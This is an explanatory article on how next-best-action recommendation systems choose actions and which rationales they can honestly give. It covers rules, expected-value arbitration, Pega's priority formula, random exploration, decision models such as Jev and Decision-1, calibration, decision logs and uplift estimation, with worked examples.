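# Explainable next-best-action systems: what reasons they can credibly give for a recommendation

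## What a next-best-action system is and what an explanation of it claims

A next-best-action system is software that compares the actions an organisation could take for one person or case at a given moment and ranks one of them first. That action, the next best action, may be a phone call, a discount, a credit offer, a follow-up appointment or nothing at all. *Next Best Action* (Ramachandiran, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the ride-hailing company Lyft, includes "no intervention" as an action with zero cost, so the system compares every coupon with leaving the rider alone. Many of these systems also show a reason beside the recommendation, called a rationale, which may be a list of factors or a written sentence.

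Suppose a retention agent at a phone company, whose job is to keep customers from cancelling, opens the file of a man whose contract runs out in three weeks. The screen shows "Call this customer" and, under it, "Recommended because the customer is likely to leave." She has a few seconds to decide whether to call.

The scene is invented, but real systems produce very similar sentences. *Causal Predictive Optimization and Generation for Business AI* (Zhao, Jena and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that LinkedIn built for its own business sales staff. One of its explanation templates, the "Churn Flag", fills in the target date for the customer's renewal and recommends getting in touch to assess the risk of churn (the customer leaving). The conclusions a reader can draw from such a message depend on how the software chose the recommendation and how it produced the explanation, and separate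 components may do these two jobs.

### From expert systems to marketing software

Software that gives advice and can explain it dates back at least to the 1970s, when researchers built MYCIN, an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists) that advised doctors on diagnosing and treating infections. *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, 2021) describes its two explanation commands. "Why" moved up the chain of rules to the program's current goal, and "how" moved down the chain to show how the program had reached a goal. The explanation was a trace of the rules that had produced the advice, so the two were unlikely to conflict. These traces suited the engineers who maintained the rules better than they suited lay readers. Interest in them faded along with expert systems after the mid-1980s, and explanation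 became an active research topic again only with the recent successes of machine learning.

Business software kept using rules, and by the mid-2000s consultants were promoting "decision management", which meant automating large volumes of routine decisions with business rules and statistical models of past customer behaviour. Next-best-action marketing developed alongside it. This approach starts with the customer who has just phoned or logged in, and the best action may be to fix a complaint, whereas a traditional campaign starts with a product and looks for people to sell it to. Taylor's *Next Best Action* presents the approach as a growth area of decision management that brings marketing and customer service together. FICO's *Data Mining, Predictive Analytics and Markets of 1* quotes an article in which Rob Walker of the software firm Chordiant described combining predictive models, "once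 the province of statisticians", with business rules designed for ordinary users.

Adoption was uneven. When the larger vendor Pegasystems acquired Chordiant, the trade blog Customer Experience Matrix (2010) observed that few independent decision engines remained and that most firms relied on the features built into each channel. BCG's *What Is Next Best Action?* says that marketers defined decisions by hand until recently, though this account deserves less weight because it comes from a consultancy.

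Online shops came to explanations differently. The survey *Display Content, Display Methods and Evaluation Methods of the HCI* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces early explainable recommender systems to two ideas: the shop suggests an item because it resembles things the customer already knows, or because similar customers liked it. Here too, the reason given was nearly the same as the algorithm.

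Today Pega sells real-time recommendations for call-centre agents, LinkedIn's system directs its sales staff, and the Lyft paper concerns who should get a ride discount in a given week. In retail, *Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (2026) examines recommendations to buy a product again. A language model supports these with evidence such as how often and how recently the shopper bought the product. Credit scoring and clinical decision support have the same basic structure. These systems typically combine written rules with models learned from data. A person can still read the rules, much as MYCIN's users did, but the learned part may be far harder to follow.

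### Prediction, recommendation and decision

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding interpretation of the EU's AI Act, defines three kinds of output. A prediction is an estimate of an unknown value from known ones. A recommendation suggests a specific action, product or service. A decision is a choice the system makes without human intervention. Under the guidelines, a recommendation becomes a decision once software applies it automatically.

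At the phone company, "a 60 per cent chance that this customer cancels within a month" is a prediction. The predicted probability of an outcome is usually called a propensity. "Call this customer" is a recommendation. If the same software texted the customer a discount without anyone reviewing it first, that would be an automatic decision. The underlying model could be identical in all three cases, but they differ in whether someone who could disagree reads the rationale before anything happens.

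LinkedIn's tools show the step from prediction to recommendation. *Unlocking Sales Growth* (2023) describes an earlier product that gave sales staff each account's churn risk and its propensity to buy more, with a short narrative of the main reasons. Staff decided for themselves what to do, and the paper listed next best actions as a future addition. The system that Zhao and colleagues describe also recommends whether to boost engagement, prevent churn or promote an upsell.

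Arbitration is the step that combines predictions, values, costs and rules to pick one action among those allowed. It uses information that no prediction contains. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) describes a lender that grants credit to someone with a fairly high probability of default because the interest rate is high enough to cover the risk. In the paper's marketing example, a firm that multiplies each customer's chance of buying by the likely size of the purchase may rank its customers quite differently from a firm that looks only at the chance of buying. A complete explanation of the prediction can therefore leave out arbitration entirely.

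### Faithful reasons and plausible reasons

The learned part of the system can be an interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a points score, which serves as its own explanation because a person can follow its calculation. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that runs after the model has produced its output. A common form is feature attribution, which assigns each input a number for its share in the result. Researchers disagree about when to prefer an interpretable model to an opaque one with a post-hoc explanation.

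*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be good. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other. The paper is about language-processing software, but its definitions also apply to other models.

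Suppose the phone company trains a second program to write its rationales, using a few thousand notes in which experienced agents explained past retention calls. The churn model has given this customer a high score mainly because of his postcode and the age of his handset. The writing program has no access to that calculation. It has learned what agents' notes look like, and from the customer's file it produces "He has contacted support three times this month about billing." This is true, and billing problems often drive customers away, so the agent believes the reason and opens the call with an apology about the bills. But the reason is plausible without being faithful, because deleting all three contacts from the file and rerunning the model would not change the score. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that when a text generator learns from explanations people wrote, plausibility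 dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness.

They warn about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, because the judge has no sign that it is false. Reading it more carefully would not help because, as they point out, people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation.

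Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that somebody still has to verify. Their example is attention, a mechanism in some neural networks that weights parts of the input. Researchers had taken those weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also think it a mistake to demand perfect faithfulness. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. The practical question is whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task or group of cases. That seems right for a call centre, where a rationale that names the main drivers and omits minor ones would do no harm.

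### What "because the customer is likely to leave" asserts

Faithfulness settles whether a reason matches the system. It leaves open what the reason is a reason for, and a rationale may claim any of three things:

- **About the score:** what moved a prediction.
- **About the choice:** why this action beat the others.
- **About the effect:** that the action will change the outcome.

The agent's sentence supports only a limited claim about the score. "Likely to leave" means that the predicted probability of cancellation is high, but it doesn't identify the inputs that raised it. The sentence doesn't compare a call with alternatives such as a cheaper plan, an email or no contact, so it gives no reason to prefer the call. The chance that the man leaves is also different from the effect a call would have on that chance. He may have a 60 per cent chance of cancelling whether or not she rings, perhaps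 because he is moving abroad.

She will probably hear all three claims anyway. Confalonieri and colleagues, citing Tim Miller's survey of the social sciences, report that people tend to understand an event by asking why it happened instead of some other event. A "because" after an instruction therefore sounds like the result of a comparison. Listeners also infer the claim about the effect, because telling someone to call makes little sense unless calling helps. A colleague who said the same words would normally mean all three claims.

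A claim about the score is the easiest to support. The firm needs the model's output and a check against its records that, for example, about 60 in 100 customers with a 60 per cent score go on to cancel. If the rationale names inputs ("his data use has halved"), the firm also needs reason to think that the explanation accurately reflects how the model produced the score.

Supporting a claim about the choice requires a record of which actions the rules allowed, how each one ranked, and what would have changed the result. Attributions for the prediction do not provide this. Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that a feature with a large weight in a prediction may have no influence on the decision that follows. If the phone company's rules send a call to everyone in the last month of a contract, the churn score played no part in this recommendation, however high it was. The direct test is to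 change an input, rerun the whole system and see whether it recommends a different action. A counterfactual explanation states what would have to differ for the output to change.

The true reason for a recommendation can also be one that nobody would think to include in an explanation. In LinkedIn's system, the component that makes the final choice among the three actions learns from the sales staff's clicks. It scores plus one when they follow the link in an alert and minus one when they dismiss it. Part of an accurate reason for showing "prevent churn" might then be that staff tend to open such alerts. In the Lyft design, the budget and other constraints generally lead to a policy that assigns probabilities to actions, so if the model classes two riders alike, one may get a coupon and the other not, purely by chance.

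A claim about the effect of a call requires comparing customers the firm called with similar customers it did not call. This effect is known as uplift, the change in an outcome's probability caused by taking an action rather than not taking it. The best evidence comes from an experiment that chooses at random which customers to call. Even then, nobody can observe the same customer both called and not called, so the evidence is an average and supports claims such as "customers of this kind cancel less often when we call them".

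Ordinary records can be misleading here. If agents have always called the customers who seemed angriest, the records will show more cancellations among those they called, and the calls will look harmful. Background factors like anger, known as confounders, can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. *Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail* (2025) reports that accounting for several confounders allowed its analysis to get the correct sign.

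Looking more closely at the model's inputs does not show what makes customers renew, either. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, part of the documentation for the popular attribution tool SHAP, gives a retention example in which the number of bugs a customer has reported is among the three most important factors. *Prediction v.s. causal inference*, a set of notes on the same kind of model, adds that customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew, presumably because they use the product heavily. An attribution that shows this pattern may be faithful to the model, but it does not imply that adding bugs would increase renewals. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe the same limit for counterfactual explanations, which identify what causes the system's output but do not necessarily reveal causes outside the system.

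Systems that estimate uplift have a better, though conditional, basis for claims about effects. Ramachandiran and colleagues write that every action in their framework carries a "transparent, causal, and constraint-verifiable rationale". The causal part depends on two assumptions about Lyft's historical data: that the recorded variables capture every common cause of who received a coupon and what happened afterwards, and that every kind of rider had some chance of receiving every available action. They acknowledge that an unrecorded common cause would leave a bias that their correction cannot remove. Even if an explanation described the whole calculation accurately, its claim that a coupon will lead a rider to take a ride would still depend on those assumptions.

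## How the system chooses an action

A next-best-action system usually works in stages. Rules first remove actions the organisation may not take or does not want to. Models then predict what would happen under each remaining action, and arbitration ranks the actions. Some systems occasionally replace the top-ranked action with a random one to learn from the result. A log stores the details of the case. Any stage before the log can determine which action is chosen, so whoever writes the rationale needs to know which stage did.

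### Rules that remove actions

Pega Academy's *Action arbitration*, a training lesson for Pega's marketing software, uses a retail bank to illustrate three kinds of rule. Eligibility rules determine who may receive an offer, so the bank offers a credit card only to customers aged 18 or older. Applicability rules depend on the customer's current situation. For example, the bank shows a retention offer instead of a credit card to someone who is likely to leave soon. Suitability rules hold back offers that would be wrong for the customer, such as a 30-year mortgage for someone with large debts.

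Contact rules also apply at this stage. They cover opt-outs, limits on how often the firm may call or write, and pauses customers have requested.

When the rules leave only one action, they are the whole reason for the recommendation, and anyone can check it by reading them. The reason is harder to check when a rule contains a prediction. Firms that use Pega's software can build models of churn or default into these rules, and the bank's retention rule depends on an estimate of who is about to leave. "Because the customer is likely to leave" would then be an accurate reason for dropping the credit card from the list, but it would not explain why one retention offer was chosen over another.

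### Predictions, values and costs

The system needs a separate prediction for each action that the rules allow. A single churn score cannot rank a call against a discount, because the customer has the same score whichever one the firm chooses. Arbitration also needs to know what the outcome is worth and what each action costs. For an outcome that either happens or does not, the general formula is:

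Expected value of an action = p × (V − s) − c

Here p is the probability of the outcome if the firm takes the action, V is the value of the outcome, s is the cost the firm pays only if the outcome happens, and c is the cost it pays either way. The system evaluates the formula for every allowed action, including doing nothing, and picks the action with the highest result.

Suppose another customer of the phone company is worth $400 if she stays. The company can leave her alone, call her or offer her a discount.

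| Action | Chance that she stays | Cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 0.80 | None | 0.80 × $400 = $320 |
| Call her | 0.84 | $8 in any case | 0.84 × $400 − $8 = $328 |
| Offer a discount | 0.86 | $60 if she stays | 0.86 × ($400 − $60) = $292.40 |

The call is the best of the three actions. Out of 100 customers like her, 80 would stay without any offer, 84 would stay after a call, and 86 would stay with the discount. Calling all 100 costs $800 and keeps four more customers, worth $1,600. The discount keeps six more, worth $2,400, but the firm would give away $5,160, mostly to people who would have stayed anyway. A system that ranked the actions by the probability of staying would pick the discount, which is the worst of the three.

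So an accurate rationale for the call would be something like "A call should raise her chance of staying by four points, which is worth $16 and costs $8." Her risk of leaving is not the reason. The call would have exactly the same advantage over doing nothing if the two probabilities were 0.34 and 0.30. (Whether the firm has good grounds for believing in those four points is a separate matter, which depends on how it estimated them.)

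Suppose she asked the company last week not to phone her for a month. The contact rule removes the call, and doing nothing beats the discount by $27.60, so the system recommends doing nothing. This recommendation depends on two stages, because the rule removed the best action and its cost made the discount worse than doing nothing. If she had asked for no contact of any kind, the rule alone would have determined the recommendation, and the predictions would have been irrelevant.

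### A commercial version of the formula

Pega Academy teaches a formula that multiplies four numbers:

Priority = P × C × V × L

P is the propensity, which here means the likelihood of a positive response such as accepting an offer. The software's standard model for web pages predicts whether the customer will click on a banner. C is a context weight, which can give priority to retention when a customer gets in touch to close an account. V is the business value of the action in dollars. L is a "business lever", a number that managers set by hand to shift the ranking towards their own goals. In the lesson's example, C and L are percentages between 0 and 100.

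The lever can easily become the real reason for a recommendation. The lesson describes a mortgage department that wants its offer shown even though a credit card ranks slightly higher. In an invented example, a card with a propensity of 0.03 and a value of $200 scores 6, and a mortgage with a propensity of 0.004 and a value of $1,200 scores 4.8. If a manager sets the card's lever to 75 per cent, its score drops to 4.5 and the mortgage wins, although nothing about the customer has changed. A rationale that mentioned her interest in mortgages would be misleading, because she is predicted to be much more likely to accept the card.

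Pega evidently expects its users to look into this. A course guide from Pega Academy (2026) has one lesson on how business levers affect arbitration and another on the effect of engagement policies, Pega's name for the three kinds of rule.

The formula has no separate term for cost, so a firm has to subtract costs from the value beforehand. This works for a discount, which the firm pays only if the customer accepts, but it understates the cost of a call, which the firm pays whatever happens. For example, an $8 sales call with a 2 per cent chance of earning $400 has an expected value of zero after costs, because 0.02 × $400 is $8. The formula instead multiplies 0.02 by the net value of $392 and gives $7.84, so the call looks worth making.

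Sometimes the ranking doesn't use a prediction. Pega's *arbitration strategy*, which documents an older version of the software, describes a fixed propensity of 1 for firms that choose not to use propensities. The other factors then decide the order, so any rationale based on what the customer is likely to do would be false.

Oracle's *Next best recommendations* describes nearly the opposite design. A model scores each action from 0 to 1 for the probability that the customer will be interested, and those scores determine which actions are most relevant. The description doesn't mention value or cost. "You are likely to be interested in this" may be a complete and honest reason in such a system, though the ranking can favour the kind of expensive discount that was not chosen in the retention example. Oracle also lets staff select the actions by hand, in which case the reason is that a staff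 member chose them.

### Random exploration

A system that always takes the top-ranked action learns very little about the others. If the phone company never offers the discount, it never finds out whether 0.86 was correct. A component that learns from clicks, as LinkedIn's does, has the same problem because it gets no click data on alerts the system never shows.

A contextual bandit is an algorithm designed for this situation. It chooses an action using the available information about the case, receives the result of that action only, and updates its estimates. The name refers to slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler has to divide his coins between the machine that has paid best so far and the machines he has hardly tried.

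The simplest method, called epsilon-greedy, picks an action at random in a small fixed share of cases. If the phone company does this 6 per cent of the time with three allowed actions, each action gets 2 per cent of customers through the random draw. The call also gets the remaining 94 per cent because it is the top-ranked action. So two in every 100 customers like the one above receive the discount only because of the random draw, even though its expected value is $35.60 lower than the call's.

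Another common method, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible values for each action, draws one value at random from each range and takes the action with the highest draw. An action with few past trials has a wide range, so the algorithm chooses it more often than its average would suggest. The choice then depends partly on the estimate and partly on the uncertainty around it, which a list of customer characteristics would not convey.

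With exploration, unlike the chance element in Lyft's coupon design, the firm gives up some expected value on purpose to get information. "We are trying this offer with a small number of customers" would be an accurate rationale. A program that writes rationales from the customer's file and the chosen action, without knowing about the draw, will produce something about her bills or her love of a bargain. That would mislead the agent, who could have overridden the discount knowing that the system itself ranked it last. (Her override would also spoil a little of the experiment, so the firm might prefer her not to.)

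### Decision models and Microsoft's demonstration

In the autumn of 2026, several companies began to sell models that choose among listed options and write no text. The first was Jev, from the start-up TypeSafe AI. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) describes it as a "System One" model, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for quick, intuitive judgement, that makes fast, structured decisions for other software to use. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) uses the term "decision model". Such a model reads a description of a situation and one or more questions, and returns a probability for each answer the developer allows. According to *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for these models, a question can ask for a choice among up to 255 named options, a score on a scale of two to ten levels,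 or the probability of "yes".

OpenAI made a similar service, the Decisions API, generally available on 22 October. *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (Mynavi News, 2026) gives the example of choosing whether to return, exchange or repair a product, which is a small next-best-action problem. Rafe and Das cite an analysis of 2,170 public software projects that call Jev, some of which use it to select actions.

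*What is Jev?* (Kumari, 2026) reports that TypeSafe deliberately leaves out a rationale so that Jev can make many quick decisions without spending computing power on a detailed explanation of each one. The surrounding software still applies the rules. In a refund example from AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, and ordinary code checks whether she is eligible and applies the limit. If the code refuses the refund, the reason is in the code, however high Jev's estimate was.

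Microsoft built Microsoft-Decision-1 by further training an existing open model, Qwen3.5-9B. According to company figures cited in Help Net Security's *Microsoft's new model helps AI agents judge their next move*, Microsoft tested the model on 36 benchmarks with nearly 150,000 questions, and its median response was about 35 times faster than that of GPT-6 Sol, a large language model. Microsoft also reports that the model's decisions changed in 1.3 per cent of cases on average when testers altered the input in eight different ways. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Decision-1 AI Model Claims 35x Faster Speed Than GPT-6 Sol* reports that nobody had independently verified the results.

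Microsoft (2026) published a next-best-action demonstration for sales staff in the same month. It compares three ways of ranking accounts: a fixed scoring formula, the general-purpose language model GPT-4o, and Decision-1. The accounts are synthetic, though the model responses are real. In the first scenario the sales representative has four prospects:

- Apex, a $76,000 expansion, where the buyer has asked for a demonstration of something that the product can already do.
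- Summit, a $210,000 sale, where the buyer wants some features that may not exist yet.
- Coastal, a $158,000 expansion, where the customer has paused all sales contact until 23 October.
- A building-permit applicant with a $3.1 million construction project, whose name resembles that of an existing customer.

Before the application accepts any model's advice, ordinary code makes Coastal wait and requires a person to check who the applicant is. These reasons are exact, and no deal size can outweigh them. For the other cases, the formula uses the size of the opportunity, the territory's shortfall against its sales quota, whether the buyer has requested a meeting, and whether the buyer needs a missing feature. All three methods produced the same ranking and the same actions. Microsoft concludes that the rules were the simplest adequate solution for this case, and they are also the easiest to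 explain.

In the second scenario, Apex now has the larger estimate, but its meeting is exploratory and it has no approved budget. Summit has a smaller pilot project that is funded and nearly ready to start. Both have requested a meeting, so the formula treats the requests as equal and puts Apex first. GPT-4o and Decision-1 both put Summit first. In one earlier run, GPT-4o suggested contacting Apex, while Decision-1 suggested researching it further.

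The comparison shows that context can change a model's recommendation in a way that this formula could not express. It does not show that using the models increases sales. Microsoft acknowledges that "Summit first" is the answer the scenario's author intended, and that adding more fields and conditions to the rules might have been the right fix.

Decision-1's choice in the second scenario is harder to explain than the formula's. Anyone can trace the formula's ranking of Apex over Summit to particular terms. Decision-1 returned only an action and a priority score, so the representative can see that it ranked Summit higher but not whether the funded pilot was the reason. The pilot is a reasonable guess, and a program could easily print that explanation beside the recommendation, but somebody would have to test it by removing the funding from the evidence and running the model again.

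The guess could be wrong because of how the options are worded or how many there are. Rafe and Das describe work by Sun and colleagues, who found that a decision model can follow an option's name instead of the description of when that option applies. An account might then get "clarify requirements" instead of "research further" partly because of how a developer worded the labels. In another study they cite, accuracy fell as the number of options grew, mainly on decisions about authorisation and risk. Neither result concerns Decision-1 specifically, but both are reasons to keep the exact wording of the options.

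### What a calibrated probability explains

Vendors of decision models emphasise calibration. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, if a calibrated model gives each of 100 customers a 60 per cent chance of cancelling, about 60 of them cancel.

The usual measure is expected calibration error. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on another decision model, defines it by sorting the predictions into bins according to their confidence and comparing the average confidence in each bin with the share that were correct:

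Expected calibration error = sum over all bins of (n ÷ N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here n is the number of predictions in the bin and N is the total. Suppose one bin holds 600 of 1,000 predictions, with an average confidence of 0.90, and 85 per cent of them are right. The other bin holds the remaining 400, with an average confidence of 0.70, and 72 per cent of them are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.02, or 3.8 per cent. Rafe and Das note that the result depends on how the tester draws the bins, so figures from different studies may not be comparable.

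*OmniDecisionBench* (2026), which tests models on images as well as text, provides some independent evidence for Jev. It measured an average error of 4.50 per cent for version 1.14 with 15 bins. But an overall figure can hide problems, and Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, objects that most outside tests check only the model's confidence in its answers, not whether the probability of every option is correct. He wrote true-or-false questions whose exact probabilities were known in advance and measured how close Jev's probabilities came. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the median for its two-way choices was 0.771, rising to 0.978 once he corrected for a hidden third answer, "unknown", which the question had not offered. This matters for arbitration because the expected-value formula needs a correct probability for every action, not only the favourite.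 The result also suggests that a menu of actions should include one for cases with too little evidence, as Microsoft's does with human review.

A calibrated probability explains one kind of choice well, namely whether to act at all. A program can accept the model's answer when the probability reaches a threshold and otherwise pass the case to a person. "Sent to you because the model's answer had only a 55 per cent probability of being right" is then a true and useful reason. The developer, not the model, sets the threshold, as Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* makes clear, and Microsoft advises developers to check theirs on examples that resemble the intended use.

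The probability still doesn't show which inputs produced it or what effect acting on it would have. A model that gave every customer a 0.80 chance of staying would be perfectly calibrated if 80 per cent of them stayed, but useless for deciding whom to call.

If a decision model gives "call" a probability of 0.70, that is its confidence that "call" is the right answer to the question. It is easy to mistake this for a 70 per cent chance that the customer stays after a call, but it would be wrong to use it as p in the expected-value formula. Checking the calibration also requires a definition of the right answer. People can read a message and agree on whether the customer is asking for a refund, but there may be no agreed answer to what the company should do next. In Microsoft's demonstration, the only standard was the author's intention.

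### What the decision record needs

These reasons can be recovered later only if the system stored them at the time. Pega's software displays some of the details. In another Pega Academy lesson, an icon beside a customer's credit card offer opens the offer's propensity and priority values. These values show why the offer outranked other offers only if the values for those offers are available too. A fuller record would contain the following.

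| Part of the record | What to store |
|---|---|
| Case | The time, and the input data exactly as the system received them |
| Rules | Every action in the catalogue, which rule removed which action, and the version of each rule |
| Predictions | For each remaining action, the probability, the outcome it refers to, the time window and the model version |
| Arbitration | The formula, all values, costs, weights, levers and budget limits, and the final score of every action |
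| Exploration | Whether a random draw decided, and the probability that each action had of being chosen |
| Decision model, if any | The exact question, the names and descriptions of the options, the probability of each, and the threshold |
| Rationale | The words on the screen, and the program or template that produced them |
| Result | Whether the reader followed the recommendation, and what happened afterwards |

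Analysts also need the selection probabilities in the exploration row to estimate from the log how well a different policy would have worked.

Storing only the inputs and rerunning the system when somebody asks for a reason often fails, because the model may have changed. Pega's adaptive models update continuously as new responses arrive, so the same customer may get a different propensity an hour later. Hosted models change as well. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) tested version 1.13.0 in September, and *OmniDecisionBench* was testing 1.14 by November. Microsoft plans to base later versions of its decision model on different underlying models. A firm that has kept the original probabilities can still show why the call ranked above the discount, even after the vendor has withdrawn the model that produced them.

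## Whether the recommended action will help

The phone company's case for calling the customer is that a call would raise the chance of the customer staying from 0.80 to 0.84, an uplift of four percentage points. The company cannot estimate that uplift from its churn score.

It is easy to assume that an action will work without measuring its effect. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Customer Churn Prediction in Telecommunications* (2026) proposes contacting the riskiest fifth of 7,043 subscribers, a group of 1,408 that includes about 937 who actually left. The paper assumes that 25 per cent of those leavers would accept an offer, values each one retained at $850, and projects savings of about $199,000 per cycle. It calls these figures illustrative. The saving would be zero if the offer changed nobody's mind, even though the churn model would be just as accurate and its explanations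 just as faithful.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians define uplift by giving each customer two potential outcomes. Y(1) is what she would do if the firm called her, and Y(0) is what she would do if it did not, with 1 for staying and 0 for leaving. Zhang, Li and Liu (2021), in *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modelling and uplift modelling*, define the effect on one person as the difference:

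Individual effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

The firm only ever sees one of the two outcomes. Leaving her alone next year would not reveal the other, because by then her contract and her circumstances will have changed, and a better model would not reveal it either. What the firm can estimate is an average over people who share her recorded characteristics, x:

Uplift(x) = average of Y(1) − Y(0) among people with characteristics x

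Zhang and colleagues note that this average is the best available estimate of the individual effect, in the sense that it has the smallest mean squared error. It is still an average. One customer's own effect can only be 1, 0 or −1, and very different groups can produce the same four points:

| Out of 100 customers | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay whether or not the firm calls | 80 | 74 |
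| Stay only if the firm calls | 4 | 10 |
| Stay only if the firm leaves them alone | 0 | 6 |
| Leave either way | 16 | 10 |
| **Total who stay after a call** | **84** | **84** |
| **Total who stay without one** | **80** | **80** |

In group B the call drives six customers away. An experiment would give the same result for both groups, 84 against 80, so the firm could not use it to work out which group it has. Even a perfect trial would not support giving the agent the rationale "a call can't hurt".

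### Estimating uplift from an experiment

If the firm decides at random whom to call, the two groups will be alike on average, in ways that nobody recorded as well as in ways that somebody did. The uplift is then a simple subtraction:

Uplift(x) = share who stay among called customers with characteristics x − share who stay among uncalled customers with characteristics x

Suppose the phone company runs a trial on 10,000 customers and calls half of them. Of the 5,000 it calls, 4,200 stay, compared with 4,000 of the 5,000 it doesn't call. The estimated uplift is four percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2.5 to 5.5 points. Now suppose 450 customers in each half resemble the woman in the example. If 378 of those called and 360 of those not called stay, the estimate is again four points, but the interval runs from −1 to 9. When the company records dozens of characteristics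 for each customer, hardly anyone matches her exactly, so analysts use models to decide whose results to pool.

The simplest method, called an S-learner, trains one model to predict who stays, with the action as an input. The analyst runs the model twice for each customer, once with the call and once without, and subtracts the second prediction from the first. Singh (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests*, points out that this method pulls estimates of the action's effect towards zero. If contract length predicts staying far better than the call does, the model may make little use of the call.

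A T-learner trains separate models on the customers the firm called and those it left alone, then subtracts one prediction from the other. The approach extends easily to several actions, with one model for each. Zhao, Fang and Simchi-Levi (2017), in *Uplift Modeling with Multiple Treatments and General Response Types*, describe its weakness. Each model learns to predict the outcome, and what predicts the outcome may have little to do with what changes it. The problem is worst when the data are noisy and the uplift is small compared with the outcome, which they say is the usual situation in practice. (A variant called the X-learner uses each group's model to fill in the missing outcomes of the other group and then fits new models to the differences. Its designers had unequal groups in mind.)

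A causal forest directly estimates the difference an action makes. It grows many decision trees, each of which splits customers so that the estimated effect differs as much as possible between branches. For a new customer, the forest gives most weight to past customers who often land in the same branches, and compares those who received the action with those who did not. It also divides the data so that a past customer's outcome does not influence that customer's own weight, because otherwise chance results could look like a pattern.

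No method wins everywhere. *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) recommends trying several kinds of model and judging them by measures designed for uplift. One such measure estimates how well a rule for choosing actions would have worked, using the trial data alone. Zhao, Fang and Simchi-Levi give each customer a number, z, and show that its average is an unbiased estimate of the rule's result:

z = y ÷ p if the trial happened to give the customer the action that the rule would choose, and 0 otherwise

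Here y is the customer's outcome and p is the trial's probability of assigning that action. If the trial calls a quarter of its customers, the outcome of each called customer whom the rule would also call counts four times, because she stands in for similar customers the trial did not call. This kind of calculation is called off-policy evaluation.

### When the firm has only past decisions

Most organisations have years of records but have not run a trial. The invented figures below show how a confounder can reverse the apparent effect of a call, in this case because agents tend to call customers who sound angry.

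| Customers who stayed | Called | Not called |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 480 of 800 (60%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Calm | 184 of 200 (92%) | 720 of 800 (90%) |
| All | 664 of 1,000 (66.4%) | 820 of 1,000 (82%) |

Among both angry and calm customers, those who were called had higher retention, yet in the bottom row calls appear to lower retention by 15.6 points. If the data records anger, an analyst can compare called and uncalled customers in the same mood and recover the true direction. If the anger was audible in the customer's voice but never recorded, no analysis of the file can detect it.

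Zhang and colleagues list three assumptions needed for such a comparison to estimate uplift. Lyft's coupon estimates relied on two of them: overlap (every kind of person had some chance of each action) and unconfoundedness (the records capture every common cause of the action and the outcome). The third is that the action one person receives doesn't affect another person's outcome. Marketing can easily violate this assumption, since a customer may forward an offer to her friends.

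Unconfoundedness is the hardest assumption to establish because analysts cannot test it with the data. They can argue for it by explaining how agents made their decisions, but collecting more records of the same kind does not make it more likely to be true. Zhang and colleagues also observe that most of the literature on uplift modelling never states these assumptions, because its methods assume randomised data. A firm can run the same software on its ordinary records and get a figure that looks like uplift even if the assumptions do not hold.

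### Targeting by risk and targeting by uplift

In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) used two field experiments to test whether the customers most likely to leave are also the ones an offer helps most. According to the prize committee's summary in the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for “Retention Futility”*, a North American membership organisation added a gift to some of its renewal letters, and a mobile operator in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. Ascarza used the results to model how customers with different histories responded. Choosing customers by predicted response gave churn rates 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points lower than choosing them by risk. In some cases, targeting the riskiest customers increased churn.

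Grewal (2019), in *Ascarza’s “Retention Futility”*, describes the comparison between the two ways of choosing as simulations using the data from both experiments, so neither was tested against the other in a live campaign. Randomised data can support such a comparison, for the reason given above, but a live test would also have detected any change in customers' behaviour since the experiments.

In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) found a similar result outside marketing. In 2017 the City University of New York and the behavioural-science group ideas42 ran a trial with 25,167 community-college students who had not yet renewed their applications for federal financial aid. All received the college's usual emails, and half also received texts and emails with reminders, tips and offers of help. The extra messages raised the share who applied by the June deadline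 from 37 to 43 per cent, and from 38 to 50 per cent in a second trial in 2018.

Athey and colleagues then used the 2017 data to estimate what would have happened if the university had sent the messages to only half the students, chosen in different ways.

| Which half gets the messages | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% |
| Students least likely to apply without a message | Under a third |
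| Highest uplift according to a causal forest | About 68% |
| Highest uplift according to a simpler model | About 75% |

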